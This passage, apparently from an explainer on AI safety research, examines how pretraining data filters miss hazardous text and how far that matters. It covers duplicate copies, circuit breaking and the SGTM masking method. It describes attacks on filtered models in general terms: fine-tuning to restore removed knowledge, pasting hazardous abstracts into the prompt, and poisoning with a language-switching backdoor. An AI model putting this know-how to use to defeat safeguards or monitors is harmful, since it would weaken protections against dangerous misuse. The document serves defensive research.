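A model that still lags behind after reading thousands of relevant papers twice would probably not gain much, on the same test, from a few dozen papers that a filter missed. But the test covers a broad subject, so it is weak evidence of whether the model could learn one specific procedure. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms, since an attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to get, and the benchmark and its collections of papers cost more than $200,000 to make.

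By contrast, Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model's prediction error. Yet their filter had probably let through far more medical text during pretraining. If medical documents are of average length, the 1% it missed comes to very roughly 20 million tokens over the training of the one-billion-parameter model, about 200 times as much as the attack used.

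This suggests that medical text scattered through pretraining teaches a model much less per token than concentrated fine-tuning does. But part of the gap could arise because the documents the filter missed contain little medicine, or because a fine-tuned model can lower its prediction error by learning how medical papers are written without learning many medical facts.

#### When the model reads the missed text

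Text that the classifier misses early in training still affects the final model. Rathi and Radford delayed filtering until 40% of the way through training and found it about ten times less effective than filtering from the start. In the poisoning experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching attack, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned examples. A developer who discovers halfway through a training run that the classifier has been missing content therefore can't rely on clean data in the second half to undo the damage.

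### Copies of the same passage

A popular paper may appear in a corpus as a preprint, a publisher's PDF and a web page that quotes part of it. A filter may catch the recipe for Tessaly blue on the short web page and miss it in the 30,000-token PDF, or the reverse. The model still trains on the missed copy, so catching the other only reduces how often the recipe appears in the training data.

If the copies are identical, the filter gives them all the same score and catches either all or none. The table compares this case with one where the copies differ enough for the filter to catch or miss each one independently. In both cases, the filter has a 90% chance of catching any given copy.

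| Copies of the recipe | Chance of a leak if identical | Chance of a leak if different | Average number of copies the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 10%, and all 5 get through | 41% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 10%, and all 20 get through | 88% | 2 |

On average, the same number of copies gets through whether they are identical or different, so which case is worse depends on how many times the model must read the content to learn it. If it needs ten readings, identical copies are more dangerous, because a classifier that misses one misses all 20. Removing duplicates solves this. If one reading is enough, different copies are more dangerous, because at least one of the 20 will probably get through. A tool that compares whole documents may also fail to recognise a PDF and a web page as copies.

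O'Brien and colleagues used deduplicated web data, but they trained the filtered models on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, which took slightly more than one pass through the smaller filtered corpus. The filtered models therefore trained on some documents twice, possibly including some that the filter had missed.

Duplicates can also help a developer find missed passages. If the filter catches the recipe on the web page, the developer can search the kept documents for long runs of the same words, find the PDF and remove it too. The filter should score every copy before the pipeline removes duplicates. Otherwise the pipeline might keep only the PDF, and the developer would never learn that the recipe was in the corpus. The search would still miss translations and paraphrases.

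### Hazardous text in the prompt

A filtered model can use hazardous information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version the model saw only the question, and in the open-book version it also saw the abstract, which made the answer easy to find. The filtered models did well on the open-book questions.

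The team then tried *circuit breaking*, a type of fine-tuning that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Models with this safeguard often failed the open-book questions even though the text they were given contained the answer. Combining circuit breaking with filtering protected better against several kinds of attack than either did alone. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

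Given this result, a developer gains less by closing a blind spot in the filter. If the tile paper is easy to find online, an attacker can paste its supplement into the prompt whether or not the model trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues note that a language model probably adds little in such cases, because the attacker could have used the search tool directly. Filtering matters more for passages that are hard to find, and these may be the ones in supplements and old scans that a filter is most likely to miss.

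### Training that tolerates missed text

*Beyond Data Filtering* proposes a training method that limits the damage from imperfect labels. The method, Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted knowledge:

1. Text that the classifier confidently labels as hazardous can change only the reserved part.
2. For some of the text labelled as harmless, training switches the reserved part off, so the model learns to work without it.
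3. All other text, including whatever the classifier missed, trains the whole network as usual.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero, which removes the knowledge stored there.

In the story experiment, the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer. Spanish stories that the classifier missed could have changed any part of the network, but they mostly changed the reserved part, probably because the labelled stories had already taught the model to process Spanish there.

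When the classifier missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, the finished model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, about 0.7% of the missed text leaked through. With ordinary filtering the leak is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. The leak stayed between 0.5% and 2% in the 64-million-parameter model as long as the classifier missed no more than 40% of the Spanish, and it was larger in smaller models.

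The main drawback of SGTM is that it uses compute less efficiently. In a second experiment, which tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the SGTM model had the general knowledge of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute. The team expects SGTM to be as vulnerable as filtering is when hazardous text is supplied in the prompt.

It is unclear whether SGTM would help with blind spots, because it was tested on Spanish stories, where nearly every word identifies the language, and the classifier's simulated misses were random. The recipe for Tessaly blue uses the same words as harmless pottery manuals, so the model might store it in the ordinary part of the network, which SGTM does not remove. A fairer test would hide one kind of document from the classifier, such as every supplement, and measure how much of its content remains in the model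 after removal.

### Do filters tolerate some leakage?

The Wikipedia experiment supports the view that a filter can miss some text and still work. The weaker filter removed only articles labelled as biology and left any biology in articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. A stricter filter removed those articles too.

| Filter | Compute an unfiltered model would need to match its biology knowledge | Fine-tuning needed to undo it |
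|---|---|---|
| Biology articles only | About 5% of the original | 85 million tokens |
| Biology and related articles | About 4% of the original | 92 million tokens |

The biology left in related articles made little difference, and removing those articles did much more damage to the model's knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment. Rathi and Radford's models also suggest that missed content has little effect, since they scored low on medical exams even though an imperfect classifier had filtered their data.

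They found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they say the benefit might shrink in very large models, which could learn a dangerous ability from a few samples that slip past the filter. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, so their results can't rule this out. They also warn that a classifier trained to recognise medical knowledge may pass text that improves a model's medical ability without looking medical. *Beyond Data Filtering* cautions that its models were far smaller than leading ones, and that biology was about 4% of its training text, probably a much larger share than real hazards would make up.

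The evidence that some missed content is tolerable comes from small models and broad subjects. It supports accepting some scattered errors, such as a stray medical sentence in a history article, but not leaving a complete procedure in the data, because none of these experiments tested whether a model could learn one from a few readings. A developer with little money for fixing blind spots should therefore start with the places where whole procedures can get through, such as unread supplements and the unread ends of long documents.

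Rathi and Radford believe filtering would be useful even if large models could learn from a few samples. A model with little background knowledge would have to reason at length about a hazardous task, which would give a monitoring system more text to check. But this helps only when the developer runs the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run it without a monitor.

Researchers could directly measure how many readings a model needs to learn a passage by planting the recipe for Tessaly blue in training data 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times and then asking the model for the proportions and firing temperature. They wouldn't need to train each model from scratch, because they could resume training from a saved halfway point of an existing model, as Souly and colleagues did in their language-switching experiments. The test should compare exact copies with paraphrases at several model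 sizes. If larger models need fewer readings, a filter that is good enough for a small research model may not be good enough for a large one.
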